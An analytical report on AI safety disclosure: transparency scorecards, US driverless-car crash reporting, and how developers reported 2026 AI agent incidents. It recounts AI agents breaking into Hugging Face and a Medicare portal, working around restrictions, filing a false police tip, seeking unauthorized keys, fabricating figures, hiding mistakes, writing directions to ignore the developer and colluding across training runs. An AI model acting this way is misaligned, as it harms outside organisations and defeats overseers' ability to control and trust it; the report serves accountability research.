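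The researchers contacted 23 companies, and seven agreed to write a report on their main model. Among those that refused, one said it was not an AI developer, another said its team was too busy, and a third said this kind of transparency was not appropriate for a company that sells to other businesses. The researchers themselves wrote reports for six of the companies that had not sent one, including Anthropic and xAI.

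The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM got 95, and Midjourney and xAI got 14 each. The spread between subjects is just as wide:

| What the company disclosed | Companies out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| Who supplied the computing power | 9 |
| A list of the risks it considered | 9 |
| A list of the safeguards it trained into the model | 8 |
| How it protects the model's weights from theft | 8 |
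| The level at which a risk becomes unacceptable | 7 |
| Results of risk tests, at the time of release | 4 |
| How well the safeguards work | 3 |
| How much computing power the final training run used | 2 |
| How far the training data overlapped with the test questions | 0 |

Companies usually name their risks and safeguards, but few publish measurements of them. The theory of disclosure costs predicts this for safeguards, and the researchers offer a similar explanation for the risk tests, which is that good capability scores sell products, while published risks could be used in a lawsuit. The missing figure for overlap between training data and test questions matters because a model that has seen the questions in training can get a high score without having the ability being tested.

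Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency has got worse, because the average score fell from 58 in 2024. But they also changed the test, which weakens the comparison. They kept only nine of the 100 questions unchanged and made several of the others stricter. In 2024, for example, a company could get a point for describing its model's capabilities in terms as broad as "text generation". They also added companies that had never taken part. There is better evidence that some individual companies disclose less than they did. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published its model's computing power, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but none of them in 2025.

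In this index, unlike the institute's, companies clearly raise their scores by responding. The researchers sent all 13 companies their draft scores and let them correct or add to the record. On average, companies clarified or updated their disclosures for 19 indicators, and scores rose by almost ten points, with AI21 Labs gaining 19 points. A difference of five or ten points between two companies may therefore reflect only that one of them had someone with time to reply.

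### AI agents

Both indexes concentrate on developers and their models. The AI Agent Index instead covers 30 products built on models, such as web browsers that shop for the user and assistants that carry out office tasks. The researchers used public information up to the end of 2025 and corresponded with the developers. According to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, they found no public information for 198 of 1,350 items, or about 15%. The share was much higher for safety items, at 64% for browser agents, 63% for business agents and 43% for chat agents.

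Developers of 25 of the 30 agents disclosed no results from their own safety tests, and for 23 there were no results from outside testers. Only four agents, two from OpenAI and one each from Anthropic and Google, had their own safety documents. Leon Staufer, who led the work, said that many developers "tick the AI safety box" by pointing to the underlying model. Customers learn little from this about an agent that can spend money or read email, because some of the danger comes from the tools and permissions its developer added. Almost all the agents from outside China run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, but the agents' developers can still test their own products.

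### Which patterns hold up

A single unusual company can create a pattern in a sample of nine or 13. IBM is the company most likely to have this effect in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, so the averages are worth recalculating without it.

| Group | Average score | Average without IBM |
|---|---|---|
| Main model has open weights (5 companies) | 50 | 39 |
| Main model has closed weights (8) | 35 | 35 |
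| Sells mainly to businesses (4) | 68 | 59 |
| Sells to consumers, or to both (9) | 29 | 29 |
| Based in the United States (9) | 43 | 37 |
| Based elsewhere (4) | 36 | 36 |

Most of the advantage for open-weight developers disappears when IBM is excluded. AI21 Labs scored 66, but Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta averaged only about 30, below the average for developers of closed models. A developer can release a model's weights and still disclose little about how it made the model.

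**Country.** The American lead shrinks to about a point. Alibaba and DeepSeek had the same result on 88 of the 100 indicators, so they add little more evidence than one company would. The researchers had a Chinese speaker on the team but admit that they may have missed documents. In the AI Safety Index, the only companies with failing overall grades in July 2026 were xAI (United States), DeepSeek (China) and Mistral (France).

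**Business or consumer product.** Business-focused companies scored higher than consumer-focused ones, even with IBM excluded. Participation doesn't fully explain the gap. All four business-focused companies wrote their own reports and averaged 68, while Google, Meta and OpenAI also wrote theirs and averaged about 36. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers take on some of a model's risks and so ask more questions about it. But Amazon, one of the four, scored only 39, and business agents did almost as badly as browser agents in the AI Agent Index. A safer conclusion is that IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, three fairly small players in the model market, have chosen openness as a selling point.

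These developers may also lose little by being open. IBM disclosed that its model cost about $10 million to build, but companies at the frontier can learn little from that figure. The developers whose models probably took the most computing power disclose the least about how much they used.

Market leaders are not consistently open about the dangers of their systems, and their openness varies by subject. Anthropic and OpenAI met none of the nine indicators on computing power, but they met three of the five on risks and four of the five on safeguards in the model. Only IBM did better on risks and safeguards combined. xAI, which Wan and colleagues also place at the technical frontier, met none of the indicators on either subject, and Google met one on risks and two on safeguards.

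These scorecards cannot test Ding's prediction that advanced labs report a smaller share of the dangers they find, though their results appear to contradict it. They record whether a company published any risk results, and nobody outside the company knows how many it left unpublished.

Nearly all of the 13 companies publish capability scores, but most do not publish risk results. This is the firmest finding because it does not depend on comparing one kind of company with another. The AI Agent Index shows the same imbalance in a different set of products.

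Companies also respond differently to different questioners, so a single questionnaire can misrepresent how willing a company is to share information. Z.ai returned all three of the institute's surveys but did not reply to the university researchers. In 2025, Meta wrote a report for the researchers but ignored the institute's survey and did not report to the OECD. Microsoft sent the OECD 60 pages but declined the researchers' request.

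### What the scores leave out

All these projects score what a company has made public, which may differ from what it does. In 2023, leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, including one to protect their model weights. Wang and colleagues later scored 16 of the companies on 30 indicators, using evidence published up to the end of 2024. They found that 11 of the 16 had published nothing about how they protected their weights. Some of the 11 may have had excellent security but seen no reason to describe it.

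A common objection to asking companies about their security measures is that the answers could help thieves. Wan and colleagues reply that a company can describes its measures in general terms at little or no risk. Their results support this view. Eight of the 13 companies disclosed enough to get the point for this question in 2025, including Anthropic and Google, which cite security as a reason for not disclosing information on other subjects. The researchers believe that some of the eight published the information because the index included the question.

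Mistral has objected to the AI Safety Index on other grounds, telling Axios that the method penalises companies with open weights because their customers decide how to adapt a model and which safety controls to add. This is a fair point about some indicators, such as the one on protection against customers who retrain a model to remove its safeguards, which is very hard to provide once anyone can download the weights. But a company with open weights can still publish a safety framework or a policy on reporting incidents, and the institute found neither from Mistral. The company also came near the bottom of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, where researchers assessed it on a model with closed weights.

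A transparency score measures how much a company discloses, not how safe it is. IBM scored 95 because it answered nearly every question, and a company that disclosed worrying test results would get the same point as one that disclosed reassuring results. Each indicator also counts equally, so a figure for water use is worth as much as a set of risk tests. Only ten of the 100 indicators cover the model's risks and the safeguards built into it, so a company could leave out all ten and still score 90.

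The scorecards also miss what companies disclose privately. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that some of its outside testers, such as the British and American government institutes, prefer not to publish their full findings. A company that gave those testers everything they asked for would get little credit for it in an index based on public documents. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud would likewise get little credit for reporting incidents to the Chinese authorities, as Chinese law requires. Their low grades are good evidence of what the public can learn about them, but the Chinese government may know much more.

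## Driverless-car crash reports, one compulsory form filled in differently

The scorecards mostly measure what AI companies chose to publish. But since June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, has required companies with automated cars on American roads to report crashes on a standard form. It is one of the longest-running compulsory safety forms for AI systems. NHTSA publishes most of the answers, so anyone can see how differently companies fill in the form.

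### Who must report, and how fast

NHTSA served its Standing General Order on 108 companies, including carmakers, ride-hailing firms and software developers, according to Inside Global Tech (2021). By 2026 the order listed 106 companies, and those not listed have no duty to report.

The order covers self-driving systems and driver-assistance systems. A self-driving system, such as the one in Waymo's robotaxis, does all the driving, though it may work only in certain places or conditions. A driver-assistance system, such as Tesla's Autopilot, steers and controls the speed while a human watches the road. A crash can be reportable if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so a company can't avoid reporting it just because the driver took over at the last moment.

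NHTSA has relaxed the deadlines twice. In 2023 it allowed five days for some less serious crashes, as Walters and Watkins explain in *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes* (2023). The current order is the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). All deadlines run from when the company learns of the crash.

| Crash | From June 2021 | From May 2023 | From June 2025 |
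|---|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, or a pedestrian or cyclist involved | 1 day, with an update after 10 | 1 day, with an update after 10 | 5 days |
| Air bag or tow truck only | 1 day | 5 days | 5 days, but a tow counts only for self-driving systems |
| Other crash of a self-driving vehicle | Monthly | Monthly | Monthly, if damage exceeds $1,000, or the vehicle hit something or was the only one involved |

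NHTSA dropped the one-day deadline because companies had to keep staff available on weekends and holidays to meet it, while NHTSA itself often didn't follow up until days later. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* estimate that each report takes two hours, or about $250 at the assumed wages, so staff time explains little of what companies leave out.

The crash-reporting rules forbid several of the kinds of incomplete answers that AI companies gave to governments. A company must complete every field, and if it can't answer a question, it must state why. An updated report must repeat all the information instead of referring to an earlier report. The maximum fine is $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

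A company can request confidentiality from NHTSA for only three fields: the version of the driving system, whether the car was in the conditions the system was designed for, and the narrative, a free-text account of what happened. In the narrative, it must put brackets around the specific words it wants to hide. NHTSA tells companies to keep these requests narrow.

### Which crashes a company hears about

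A company can report only the crashes it knows about. Some cars send data to the manufacturer within moments of a crash, while others send little or nothing. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that a manufacturer with limited data may hear of a crash only if the owner complains, and that the owner may not mention that driver assistance was on. Robotaxi companies run their own fleets and have detailed recordings, so their reports are usually prompt and complete.

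Suppose two carmakers each have 100 reportable crashes in a year. One learns of 95 from data its cars transmit, and the other learns of 20 from owners and lawyers. If both report every crash they know of, the first will appear almost five times as dangerous.

A carmaker can learn of a crash weeks after it happens. Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio involving its BlueCruise system from a social media post two weeks afterwards, and of another in Philadelphia when federal accident investigators contacted it a month afterwards. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* cites the investigators' finding that Ford was collecting data from its cars to evaluate the system but had never designed that programme to detect reportable crashes. Consumer Reports wants companies that can monitor their vehicles to be required to identify crashes.

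NHTSA kept its rule, replying in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) that the rule already covers information from "any" source. That reply does not address information that a company could collect but doesn't. After filing its first report, a company must pass on new facts that reach it but need not look for more. As in Polinsky and Shavell's model, a duty to report what one knows gives companies a reason to know less, though there is no evidence that Ford acted on that reason.

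A company with good crash data may still report late. In August 2025, NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla because many of its reports had arrived months after the crashes. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. That November, Tesla asked NHTSA to keep marked parts of its answers to the audit confidential (*Request for Confidential Treatment*, 2025).

NHTSA acknowledges the limits of its data. First reports may be incomplete or wrong because companies must report allegations before checking them. Some companies have confused self-driving and driver-assistance systems on the form. Companies do not have to report how many vehicles they have or how far they drive them, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. NHTSA describes the order as an early warning of defects and says it is not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. When commenters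 on the order asked in 2026 for mileage to be included, NHTSA refused, saying it could request the figure in an investigation.

### Who hides the narrative

Tesla files about 85% of all driver-assistance reports, covering nearly 4,000 crashes, according to *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026). Its cars probably drive more miles with the technology on than any other company's, and they send back more data, so the count doesn't show that they are more dangerous. The crash narratives in these reports might help settle this, but Tesla hides almost all of them.

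| Company | Technology | Narratives |
|---|---|---|
| GM, Ford, Honda, Toyota | Driver assistance | Almost all public |
| Tesla | Driver assistance | 99.9% hidden as of September 2026 |
| Waymo, Zoox, Avride, May Mobility | Self-driving | Public |
| Tesla | Self-driving (robotaxis) | All hidden until May 2026, when Tesla released 17 |

The Washington Post sued to obtain Tesla's crash records. Tesla argued in court that competitors could use the data to "assess the efficacy" of its technology, The Drive reported. NHTSA sided with Tesla. Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026) reports that a federal judge accepted Tesla's argument for the narratives and the system versions. The judge was not persuaded that disclosing whether each car was in its intended conditions would do harm.

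A company also gains from the procedure, because once it has properly filed a confidentiality request, the text stays hidden until NHTSA's chief counsel rules on it. In a separate lawsuit over Tesla's information, summarised in the Justice Department's *Greenspan v. DOT* (2025), the plaintiff did not dispute that NHTSA had assured Tesla of secrecy, but argued from news stories and leaks that similar information was already public.

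The robotaxi narratives that Tesla released in May 2026 described milder crashes than its secrecy had suggested. In six of the 17 crashes listed in Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*, the Tesla was stationary when somebody else hit it. In eight, it hit a stationary object, such as a chain, a pole or a parked truck, and in two of those a remote human operator was driving. One person went to hospital. While Tesla was still withholding the narratives, Fortune (2026) compared its robotaxis unfavourably with Waymo's. Electrek, which had often criticised the secrecy, judged that publishing from the start would have improved the programme's reputation.

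Under the theory of unraveling, Tesla should have published such mild news. It may have feared that rivals reading all 17 accounts would notice that its cars had trouble with small obstacles, especially in reverse. But Waymo, which had driven more than 127 million miles without a human at the wheel, had a larger lead to protect and still published its accounts. Tesla now publishes its robotaxi accounts but hides those about driver assistance, which include fatal crashes. This is consistent with withholding its worst news, but only Tesla and the government can read the hidden accounts to check.

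A public narrative may still give little detail. In June 2026 an SUV ran into the back of a stopped Waymo car in Scottsdale, Arizona. Waymo's account, copied in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*, gives the lane, the SUV's path, the points of contact, the injuries and the rule under which the company was reporting, though it wrongly places Scottsdale in California. Tesla's account of a September crash in Dallas, in The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*, is three sentences long. Tesla reports that the car, carrying two riders, drove over a pothole at about 29 miles an hour near a work zone, and that one rider said they had sought medical care. Tesla does not mention whether the car braked or tried to steer around the pothole.

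NHTSA receives the full text, so the confidential passages are hidden only from everyone else, including state governments. Some states decide whether robotaxis may operate, but NHTSA says federal law forbids it to show state governments the hidden passages.

The form's fixed fields limit what a company can conceal. Even when Tesla hides the narrative, the public can see the city, month, time, road type and speed before the crash. Lambert's team has used these details to match Tesla's reports to fatal crashes that local newspapers had covered as ordinary accidents.

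### The Cruise crash

The most serious known omission from these reports involved Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour. She survived with serious injuries.

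Cruise staff knew about the dragging by the next morning. That day they held video calls with NHTSA and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, later found that staff had planned to play a video of the crash without explaining it. A poor internet connection probably kept the officials from seeing all of it clearly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. Cruise also left it out of the written report it sent NHTSA that day, and out of the fuller report due ten days after the crash.

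The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency, then asked Cruise for the full video and received it on 13 October. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver, partly because it believed the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise replied that it had shown the DMV the full video on 3 October.

| Authority | Date | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
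| California DMV | 24 October 2023 | Suspension of driverless permits |
| California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses passenger services | June 2024 | $112,500 |
| NHTSA | 30 September 2024 | $1.5 million, and closer supervision for at least two years |
| US Justice Department | 14 November 2024 | $500,000 criminal fine |

In the criminal case, Cruise admitted to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation, and prosecutors agreed to defer the charge. Quinn Emanuel had found no proof that employees meant to deceive regulators. It blamed poor leadership, misjudgements and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials.

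A regulator that can withdraw a permit has a stronger threat than one that can only fine. Cruise's fines came to about $2.1 million, a small sum for a business on which General Motors had spent more than $10 billion. The suspension hurt Cruise much more, because it could no longer carry passengers in driverless cars in its main market, and it soon halted operations nationwide. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

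Because reporting was compulsory, NHTSA received a report from Cruise within a day, but the report was incomplete. The form's fixed fields could record that a car had hit and injured a pedestrian. What the car did after the impact belonged in the narrative, where Cruise decided what to include. Cruise's omission was also harder to spot than Tesla's blacked-out narratives, because nothing in Cruise's text showed that information was missing.

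Officials discovered the omission because they had other sources. NHTSA still checks companies' reports against police reports, news stories and complaints from drivers. In 2026 it rejected proposals for independent checks on each report because they would delay the first warning. But its settlement with Cruise required the company to report its number of vehicles and their mileage, which the order does not require of any other company.

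### Why crashes are easier to count than AI failures

NHTSA defines a crash as a physical impact with another road user or property that results, or allegedly results, in damage, injury or death. It wanted an objective definition so that companies would make fewer judgement calls. Carmakers are unlikely to disagree, for example, about whether an air bag went off. NHTSA still had to decide some awkward cases. A car that brakes and causes two others to collide counts as involved in the crash, and a system counts as engaged if the driver tried to switch it on and failed. NHTSA has declined to require reports of near misses because of the extra work for companies.

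Failures of general-purpose models often have no moment of impact. If a coding assistant deletes some of a customer's records, the customer may notice weeks later and blame an employee, and the developer may never hear of it. If the developer does investigate, it may find that the user's instruction could reasonably have meant "delete". The 30-second rule also has no obvious equivalent, since a model's bad advice may contribute to harm months after the conversation.

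The state laws on frontier models avoid many of these cases by covering only severe events, but companies must still use their judgement. A developer in California, for instance, has to decide whether a model's deception shows "materially" greater catastrophic risk. Failure rates are also harder to calculate for AI models than for cars, which can be compared by the mile. A model's use might be measured in users, conversations or tasks, and a task can take seconds or days.

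Developers mostly answer California's incident form in their own words, so it is also much more like the narrative box than the rest of the car form. If a developer left out the worst part of an incident, as Cruise did, there might be no police report, bystander or second agency to reveal the omission.

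## How companies reported AI incidents in 2026

When AI agents got into other organisations' computer systems in 2026, some victims did not notice, and others could not tell whose agents were responsible. The public therefore depended heavily on developers to disclose these incidents. Even so, most of the best-known cases became public through someone else, such as a victim or a journalist.

The table gives the main dates, all in 2026. A dash means that the date is unclear.

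| Case | Event | Company discovered it | Those affected learned of it | An authority learned of it | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | 9–13 July | Disputed, perhaps a week late | Hugging Face noticed by itself | Law enforcement by 23 July, from Hugging Face; EU officials by August, from OpenAI | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI, 21 July |
| OpenAI's agents and a German wiki | Spring | Weeks before publication | — | European Commission, by 7 September | Outsiders first; OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September |
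| OpenAI's agent and Australia's Medicare statistics | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | By 12 August | 10 September, by email | Australian Signals Directorate, 15 September, from the agency affected | Australia's prime minister, by 24 September |
| Google's Gemini and three companies | About late July | — | — | — | Google, 18 September, after a newspaper asked |
| Anthropic's Claude and the Philadelphia police | July | About two months later | About two months later | The police were the party affected | Anthropic, 9 October |

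### Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, from 9 to 13 July, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without OpenAI's help and announced on 16 July that an AI agent had compromised its systems. It also told law enforcement agencies, according to The National (2026). Five days after the announcement, OpenAI said that the agents were its own.

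In that notice, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had discovered the activity internally, but it did not say when. In iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, people familiar with the investigation said that OpenAI did not notice for a week, by which time Hugging Face had contained the intrusion and someone had alerted the FBI. Both accounts could be true, because OpenAI could have discovered the activity itself after a week. California's 15-day deadline for reporting a critical safety incident runs from discovery, so outsiders can't tell whether a company reported on time unless they know when it discovered the incident.

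Hugging Face published a detailed report just over two weeks after the intrusion ended. OpenAI's update of 28 July consisted of seven bullet points. In one of them, OpenAI disclosed that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services and that it was notifying the owners. AI executives had already demanded more detail, and a spokesperson had told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI would publish a technical report "once the review is complete".

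OpenAI published its report on 26 August, 36 days after its first notice, alongside reports by two outside research groups. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) noted that OpenAI had still left some things out. In OpenAI's defence, it had more to examine than Hugging Face did, including its own network, the models' behaviour and the effects on other services.

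### The German wiki

In the spring, OpenAI's agents wrote roughly 18,000 posts on a dormant German-language wiki. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September, after outsiders had reported it. *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the company's leaders had known for weeks. OpenAI wrote on X that it was "past time for us to define standards" for sharing such incidents (Gizmodo, *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*).

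On 7 September the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a serious incident report about the wiki. Hennis (2026) points out in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that neither the Commission nor OpenAI would say when the report arrived. Without that date, the public cannot judge whether OpenAI met the AI Act's requirement that providers report "without undue delay".

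### The Medicare statistics portal

The Australian case is the best documented, because the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages at a senator's request. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) describes their contents. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent gained access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records or other personal information.

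In June, an OpenAI agent got into a Medicare portal run by Services Australia. OpenAI's security team found the breach while reviewing "billions" of past test and training runs, and had documented it by 12 August. OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September. The agency first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September, according to the summary of news reports in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

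These dates divide the 96 days between the breach and that first contact into three parts:

| Period | Days | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June to 12 August | 55 | OpenAI had not documented the breach, and may not have known of it |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI knew and did not tell the agency |
| 10 to 22 September | 12 | The agency had the email but had not contacted OpenAI |

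OpenAI could have shortened the first period by monitoring its agents better. A duty to report would have made no difference until somebody noticed the breach. Only the second period depended on OpenAI's willingness to share what it knew.

The government was mostly responsible for the third period, though OpenAI contributed by sending its email to an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. They read the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. Services Australia's *Report a cyber security system risk*, the agency's page for such tips, tells people to report cyber-attacks to the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity agency, instead. OpenAI described a "security vulnerability" in the email, which may have made it look like an ordinary tip. But OpenAI also said that one of its models had used the vulnerability, and offered a briefing. The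 prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

### Google and Anthropic

On 18 September Google said that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test run by an outside lab. According to Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, Google explained that the model believed it was staying within the scope of the test. Fischer and Presta report that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Google may have told the three companies much earlier.

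Anthropic disclosed its incidents itself. On 31 July it said that its models had hacked into three organisations during testing (Fortune, 2026). Its second disclosure, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October, described cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most of these cases, Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

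In one of the October cases, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Fortune reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". A false tip wastes detectives' time if they believe it, and the police had no way of knowing that a model had written this one until Anthropic told them.

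### Why the law often did not settle the matter

None of these events clearly required a report under California's SB 53. Whether EU rules required one is less certain. The table applies the two legal definitions to the known facts.

| Event | Critical safety incident in California? | Serious incident in the EU? |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Probably not. OpenAI lost control of its models, but there is no known death or injury | Unclear. The harm to property may not be serious enough, though the Commission's non-binding guidance covers cybersecurity breaches |
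| German wiki | No. There is no known injury or large-scale damage | Probably not. The posts do not fit any of the listed harms well |
| Medicare portal | Probably not, for the same reason as Hugging Face | Unclear. It was a cybersecurity breach, but in Australia, and there is no sign that it disrupted the health system |
| Gemini and three companies | Probably not. There is no known injury | Unclear, for the same reason as Hugging Face |
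| Philadelphia tip | No. There is no known injury | Probably not. The police marked the tip as spam |

The best argument for treating the Hugging Face intrusion as reportable may be that it fits California's category for models that deceive their developers. The category's exception for tests meant to provoke deception may not apply, because OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking ability. OpenAI would still have had to decide that its models had deceived it and that this materially raised the risk of a catastrophe.

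If the Medicare breach had counted as a reportable incident, OpenAI would have had to report it to California by 27 August at the latest, 15 days after documenting it. New York's 72-hour deadline, which does not yet apply, would have passed on 15 August. OpenAI emailed Services Australia two weeks after 27 August.

Criminal law did not settle the matter either, because the main American law against hacking requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without permission. Fischer and Presta explain that when an agent acts by itself, it is hard to identify anyone who had that intention. Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert, complained about OpenAI's first notice, saying that if he had committed felony hacking, lawyers would have written his press release, "not my marketing team". According to Merken and Scarcella, members of Congress have proposed a law, which its sponsor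 called a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill", that would require AI companies to report attempts to evade human oversight.

In Europe, it is also disputed whether the AI Act applies to tests. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption puts testing outside the AI Office's authority. OpenAI's statements give this argument some support, because the company said the more capable model in the Hugging Face intrusion was an internal research prototype that it never meant to release. But GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, and OpenAI did not describe that model as a prototype. If these lawyers are right, the AI Act would be weakest during testing, when developers may switch off some of a model's safeguards to find out what it can do.

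The EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI signed in 2025, leaves a similar gap. It sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but 18,000 posts on a dormant wiki do not clearly count as either. Hennis explains that the code also expects companies to consider "near misses" when they review their risks, but not to report them to the AI Office.

OpenAI treated three incidents differently under the same law. It filed a serious incident report about the wiki, which seems the least serious of the three. It gave the AI Office information about the Hugging Face intrusion, but accounts differ on whether this was a formal report. It filed no formal report on the third incident, which involved RubyGems, a public library of software, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about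 that incident and was in touch with OpenAI.

Hennis suggests why a company might report more than it has to. Under the code, filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which makes reporting less risky. OpenAI had also just said publicly that it should disclose more, and insisting on a narrow reading of the law would have looked bad. This explanation is plausible for the wiki, which was already in the news, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI filed no formal report on RubyGems.

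### The AI Office's investigation

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. That month, JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had told EU officials about their incidents. By 26 August the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) calls these requests the Commission's first regulatory move under the AI Act.

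On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Both companies had already volunteered documents. According to Constantin's summary in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Fischer and Presta instead describe OpenAI's submission as a report of the incident. The difference matters because an inadequate serious incident report could itself break the law, whereas a company that volunteers documents has no duty to send a complete set.

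The AI Office has not published a list of what was missing. The best clues are the topics that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said its requests covered:

- security, including whether companies run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of;
- evaluation by outsiders;
- how companies monitor the use of their models.

Virkkunen did not name the companies, and these topics may be the same for every developer that received a request. They go beyond any one incident. A company could fully describe what its agents did in July and still leave officials unsure whether it could happen again. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier made a similar point about the report on the wiki, saying that incident reports were "not just a tick-box" and that a company must be precise about what it intends to do.

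Formal requests have the advantage that officials can ask about an incident without first proving it was "serious". A company that fails to answer, or gives incomplete or misleading information, risks a fine. If the answers are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model with help from independent experts and demand access that may include source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. A company could still object that the research exemption places the tests outside the Act.

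When Euronews reported the investigation, the Commission had not announced any findings or fines against either company. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta still thought it unclear whether OpenAI had been required to report the Hugging Face intrusion.

American officials have also begun to demand information from companies instead of only reading their statements. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation of OpenAI in September because of the Hugging Face intrusion. He then subpoenaed the company for more details about the security of its models and the risks they pose (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, 2 October).

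### OpenAI's disclosure framework

In May, OpenAI published a framework that explains how its practices fit its legal duties in California and the EU. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* says the framework includes a standard process for investigating incidents and reporting them to outsiders. But the law did not clearly cover most of the events of 2026, so a process built around legal duties left many decisions open.

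On 16 September OpenAI announced a voluntary framework for disclosing misalignment, meaning behaviour by its models that conflicts with what their developers or users want. It published six cases at the same time. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe them:

- An unreleased model wrote summaries of its own work that included directions to ignore the developer's messages. OpenAI found 27 of these summaries.
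- During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, models tried to hide their mistakes and invented missing historical data.
- A model looked for access keys that it had no permission to use, failed to get the company earnings it needed, and made up the figures.
- Models put data and an image on public file-hosting sites without asking the user. This happened once in October 2025 and once in January 2026.
- Models in supposedly separate training runs exchanged questions and answers.
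- Agents that were working together put a workbook on public websites, although their instructions were to use only local files.

The earliest case became public about 11 months after it happened. None of the six cases clearly meets the legal thresholds. The first two come closest to California's category for deception, but OpenAI would have to report them only if they showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

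Any OpenAI employee can flag a suspected case. The company's safety and alignment teams review it and assign it to one of three tracks:

| Track | Target for publication |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation, generally for complex cases that involve third parties | Longer, with no fixed number of days |

OpenAI says it favours publication when the importance of a case is uncertain. It may issue a first notice before it finishes investigating, but security, legal duties and obligations to other parties can delay the details. Employees who want a case published and are overruled can appeal to senior leaders. OpenAI therefore makes every decision about what qualifies for publication, although it says it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers and regulators. Kai Chen, who leads research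 on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the industry has no common framework "with explicit disclosure standards".

The targets are shortest for the cases that matter least to outsiders. The Medicare breach was a complex case involving a third party, so OpenAI would probably have put it on the track with no fixed target. If OpenAI had instead applied the 12-day target from 12 August, it would have published by 28 August. The targets also concern publication, but Services Australia needed a private warning well before the public heard anything so that it could fix its portal.

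The Medicare breach was not among the six cases, although OpenAI had emailed Services Australia six days earlier. OpenAI had good reason to leave it out, because the agency had confirmed the vulnerability only the day before and publicity might have led other attackers to it. Readers of the announcement still got an incomplete picture of what OpenAI knew. OpenAI had called the Hugging Face intrusion its most severe event of this kind, and they could have concluded that the other cases were all about as mild as these six.

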